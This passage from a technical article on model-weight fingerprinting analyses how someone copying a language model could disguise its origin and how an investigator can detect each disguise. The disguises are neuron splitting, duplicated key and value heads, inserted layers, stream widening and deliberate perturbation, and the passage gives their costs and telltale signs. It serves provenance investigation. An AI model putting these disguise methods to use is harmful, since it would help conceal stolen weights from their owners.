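so the function stays the same. The product $W_{\text{up}}W_{\text{down}}$ is the sum of $u\,d$ over all neurons, so it also stays the same. For example, a neuron with $u = (1, 0)^{\top}$ and $d = (2, 4)$ can become two neurons with the same $u$ and with down rows $(0.5, 1)$ and $(1.5, 3)$. Either way, the contribution to the product is a matrix with rows $(2, 4)$ and $(0, 0)$.

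The gate product $W_{\text{gate}}W_{\text{gate}}^{\top}$ does change, because $g g^{\top}$ now enters the sum once for every new neuron. The investigator can correct this by counting each set of identical gate columns only once. If the copier trained the model after splitting, the columns will be only similar, so the correction will be approximate.

The robust test should also work after neurons are split. Zhu and colleagues pad the smaller set of activations with zeros when two blocks have different numbers of neurons. If a copier splits every neuron in two and shuffles the results, each original neuron has two equally good partners, and the gate and up matchings pair it with the same one about half the time. Half of the rows are padding, so the correlation between the matchings should be about 0.25, which is still about 40 standard deviations above zero with 28,672 rows. In Zhu and colleagues'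 retraining experiment, the new blocks were twice as wide as the originals, and the test matched them to the originals.

*Neurons without effect.* If a neuron contributes nothing on any input, some of its weights can take any values, yet they still enter the products. Changing these weights can therefore alter even the folded products, which stay the same under every change in the table. The investigator can look for such neurons by recording what each neuron adds to the stream on a varied set of texts. After deleting those that add nothing, the investigator should check that the output is unchanged and then recompute the products.

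In grouped-query attention, someone copying a model can give every query head its own copy of the key and value matrices it used to share. This doesn't change the layer's query-key product, which is the sum of $W_Q^{(i)}W_K^{(c(i))\top}$ over the query heads, because each shared key matrix already appears in the sum once per query head. The copier can then multiply the copies by different invertible matrices. However, the columns of all copies of one key or value head still span the same 128-dimensional space, which is extremely unlikely to happen by chance in an ordinary model.

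Inserting a layer that adds zero to the residual stream doesn't change the output, but it can disrupt comparisons that rely on layer numbers, such as HuRef, which uses the last two layers, and SELF, which uses the first eight. Methods that search for the best pairing of layers, such as GhostSpec and AWM, avoid this problem. AWM finds the pairing by solving an assignment problem on the similarities between all pairs of layers. Zhu and colleagues tested this kind of search on models with layers removed, and matched all 16 layers of a Minitron model to layers 1 to 15 and 32 of Llama-3.1-8B.

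A copier can widen the residual stream by adding coordinates that are zero for every token. The root mean square falls because it now averages over more coordinates, and the copier can compensate by reducing the gains. The function then stays the same, apart from the effect of the small constant in the normalization, and each folded product is only multiplied by a number. A rotation can hide the zeros, but the rank of the embedding matrix is still lower than its width.

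For Llama-3.1-8B, these changes would add the following numbers of weights:

| Change | Added weights | What gives it away |
|---|---|---|
| Every neuron split in two | 5.6 billion (70%) | Repeated gate columns |
| Own keys and values for every query head | 0.81 billion (10%) | Heads that span the same space |
| One inserted layer | 0.22 billion (2.7%) | A layer that adds nothing to the stream |
| Stream widened from 4,096 to 4,608 | 1.0 billion (12.5%) | Embedding matrix of rank 4,096 |

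Duplicating the key and value heads also makes the memory for past tokens four times as large. Someone copying the model could split only a few neurons with almost no overhead, but that would have little effect on any comparison.

### Approximate changes

Someone who hides a model's origin can accept a slightly worse model. *HuRef*'s products and similar invariants then change, and a simple inequality limits how much this helps. Write an invariant as one long vector $a$, and let $a + \delta$ be its value for the changed copy. If the length of $\delta$ is at most a fraction $\varepsilon < 1$ of the length of $a$, then

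$$\cos(a, a + \delta) \ge \sqrt{1 - \varepsilon^2}.$$

The angle is largest when $\delta$ is perpendicular to $a + \delta$, which gives the bound. A change of 10% leaves a cosine of at least 0.995, and a change of 50% leaves at least 0.87. Lowering the cosine to 0.1 requires a change at least 99.5% as large as the invariant.

Rounding and random noise rarely have an effect this large. A *HuRef* term multiplies four matrices. If each has independent random errors of relative size $\varepsilon$, the cosine falls to roughly $1/(1+\varepsilon^2)^2$, which is 0.98 for errors of 10%. Thakur and Khoury's measurements on models with about 30 million weights are consistent with this, although their products have only two factors. Copies rounded to eight or six bits scored 0.999. Copies with between 30% and 70% of their weights pruned scored at least 0.855, while no unrelated or distilled model scored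 above 0.004.

Deliberate changes are more dangerous than random ones. In their analysis of AWM, Zeng and colleagues put all approximate changes into an error term and assume only that the outputs remain similar. This assumption limits the error mainly in the directions that the model uses.

For example, let a block multiply its input $x$ by the 2 by 2 identity matrix, and suppose that the second coordinate of $x$ is typically only 1% as large as the first. Compare

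$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} \qquad\text{and}\qquad A' = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 10 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The output changes by about 10%, because the large new entry multiplies a very small number. But the cosine similarity between the two matrices is only 0.14, so they would look almost unrelated in a comparison of weights.

The investigator can respond by weighting each direction by how much the model uses it. Let the rows of $X$ be token vectors from real text, as they arrive at the block. Now compare $XA$ with $XA'$. If the change alters the block's output on this text by a fraction $\varepsilon$, the inequality above gives

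$$\cos(XA, XA') \ge \sqrt{1 - \varepsilon^2}.$$

In the example, the weighted cosine is 0.995. The less damage the copier accepts to the block's output, therefore, the less it can change the score. The robust test benefits from much the same effect, because it compares the values neurons produce on text. If the copier has also rotated the stream, comparing $XA$ with $XA'$ requires token vectors from both models and a way to cancel the rotation on the output side.

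This bound applies to one block at a time. The full model may tolerate larger changes to a block if those changes don't affect what later blocks compute. The tolerable change also depends on the input text, since someone copying the model may accept heavy damage on inputs that customers seldom use.

*HuRef*'s preference for rare tokens is a weakness here. Because these tokens seldom occur, their embeddings drift least in fine-tuning, but a copier could also change them with little effect on ordinary text. Common tokens would be harder to tamper with but would drift more under honest fine-tuning, so an investigator could compute the invariant terms for both.

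Thakur and Khoury measured how much utility a network loses when someone optimizes its weights to lower their similarity score. In their small networks, lowering the score to about 0.084, the level of the most similar unrelated network, reduced utility by 1.5%, a loss many copiers could accept. Staying reliably below that level reduced utility by 12%. However, this attack requires optimization, and networks of width 48 are a poor guide to how much utility a large language model would lose.

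### Costs and replies

Most exact disguises cost the copier very little accuracy and no speed. The main risk for the copier is that the weights look odd.

Scaling is a good example, because ordinary training restricts how unequal paired matrices can become. Nguyen and Montúfar (2026), in *On Parameter Symmetries and Conservation Laws in Gradient Flow*, study an idealized form of training with infinitely small steps. For grouped-query attention without rotary encoding, they prove that

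$$\sum_{i\,:\,c(i) = g} W_Q^{(i)\top} W_Q^{(i)} - W_K^{(g)\top} W_K^{(g)}$$

keeps its initial value throughout training, where the sum covers the query heads that share key head $g$. Multiplying the queries by 100 and dividing the keys by 100 would make this difference far larger than any normal initialization would. By the same argument, a gated neuron keeps its initial value of $\lVert u_j \rVert^2 - \lVert d_j \rVert^2$.

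Real training uses finite steps, and usually Adam and weight decay (a steady shrinking of the weights), so these quantities change somewhat. Nguyen and Montúfar trained a language model with plain gradient steps and found that conservation worsened for some parameter groups during a long run. An extreme imbalance is therefore a reason to look more closely, but not proof that anyone rescaled the model.

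An investigator can undo scaling without knowing which factors the copier used. Morrow describes a "rebalancing" of query and key weights that could keep them in a standard form during training. The same idea works for comparing models. Before any comparison, the investigator can put both models through these steps:

1. Fold all gains that a later matrix can absorb.
2. Scale the query and key columns of each rotary pair to equal total length, and do the same for each neuron's up column and down row.
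3. Subtract the average unembedding column from every column, if the model has a separate unembedding matrix.
4. Merge neurons with identical gate columns, and remove neurons and layers that add nothing.

The first three steps deal with replaced gains, positive scale factors and unembedding shifts. A small change in the weights normally leads to a small change in the result, so these steps avoid the instability of sorting neurons by length. The remaining symmetries are mainly reordering, sign flips, rotations and the invertible matrices between values and outputs, which products and alignment can handle.

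Using several methods makes evasion harder still, because they depend on different weights. GhostSpec and *SELF* use only attention matrices, the robust test uses feed-forward activations, and MDIR starts from the embeddings. A copier who overlooks one part of the model may be caught there. But each additional method can also add false matches. If three methods each wrongly match 1% of unrelated pairs, together they could wrongly match up to 3%.

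Comparing components separately helps when only part of a model is copied. If a quarter of the layers score 1 and the rest score 0, the average is only 0.25. Zhu and colleagues tested individual matrices of StripedHyena-Nous-7B, a hybrid model that took some layers from Mistral-7B, and found that the two models probably shared the embeddings and some attention matrices. Running many tests also requires a stricter significance threshold. Comparing every layer of one 32-layer model with every layer of another takes 1,024 tests, so a threshold of 0.01 would produce about ten false matches. The threshold of 0.0001 that Zhu and colleagues used for some of their models would produce about 0.1.

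### Why no one has a full list

All of these replies address known changes. Zhu and colleagues say that they cannot list every transformation that preserves the output of a realistic model. They designed the robust test to rely only on such transformations affecting gate and up values in the same way. They conjecture that this holds for reorderings in general but have no proof.

The theory is further along for single attention layers. Nguyen and Montúfar also prove a completeness theorem for grouped-query attention without rotary encoding. Near almost any weight setting, the only changes that preserve the layer's function are the known transformations of key heads and value heads by invertible matrices. The theorem applies only to small changes in the weights, so it doesn't cover renumbering the heads, which moves the weights to a distant point.

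The hard part is extending a complete list of symmetries from one layer to a whole network. Nguyen and Montúfar prove that a complete list of continuous symmetries for the parts gives a complete list for the whole if any two networks with the same overall function also have the same function in every part. They call this condition compositional identifiability and point out that a plain chain of matrix multiplications violates it. A transformer violates it too, because rotating the residual stream changes the function of every block but not the model's output.

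One could try to rule out rotations by considering only models with identical embeddings, but one would still have to prove that the output determines what each block does. This is difficult because the skip connections make every block add to the same stream. One block could write something that the next block removes, or two blocks could split the same computation differently. A theorem would have to show that such compensating changes are impossible for typical weights, or add them to the list of symmetries.

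*Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) proves that, under standard conditions, an invertible affine map (a matrix multiplication plus a fixed shift) relates the final-layer vectors of two models with the same behaviour. In Llama-type models, the relation is more restricted. If two models of the same width give the same probabilities, their scores differ only by a constant for each input, so with an unembedding matrix of sufficient rank, a single matrix $B$ converts one model's final normalized vectors into the other's. After gain folding, these vectors all have length $\sqrt{d}$, so $B$ must be orthogonal if they point in enough different directions. The two models can then differ at the end of the stream only by a rotation and by the lengths that normalization removes.

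No comparable result is known for the layers before it. *Identifiable Equivariant Networks are Layerwise Equivariant* (2026) describes the question as open even for a much simpler architecture, a stack of non-linear attention layers without skip connections or normalization.

Completeness theorems for a single layer usually allow any list of real vectors as input, but a layer inside a language model receives only the vectors that some sequence of tokens can produce. Two layers could agree on all of those vectors and differ elsewhere, and the models would still give identical output for every text.
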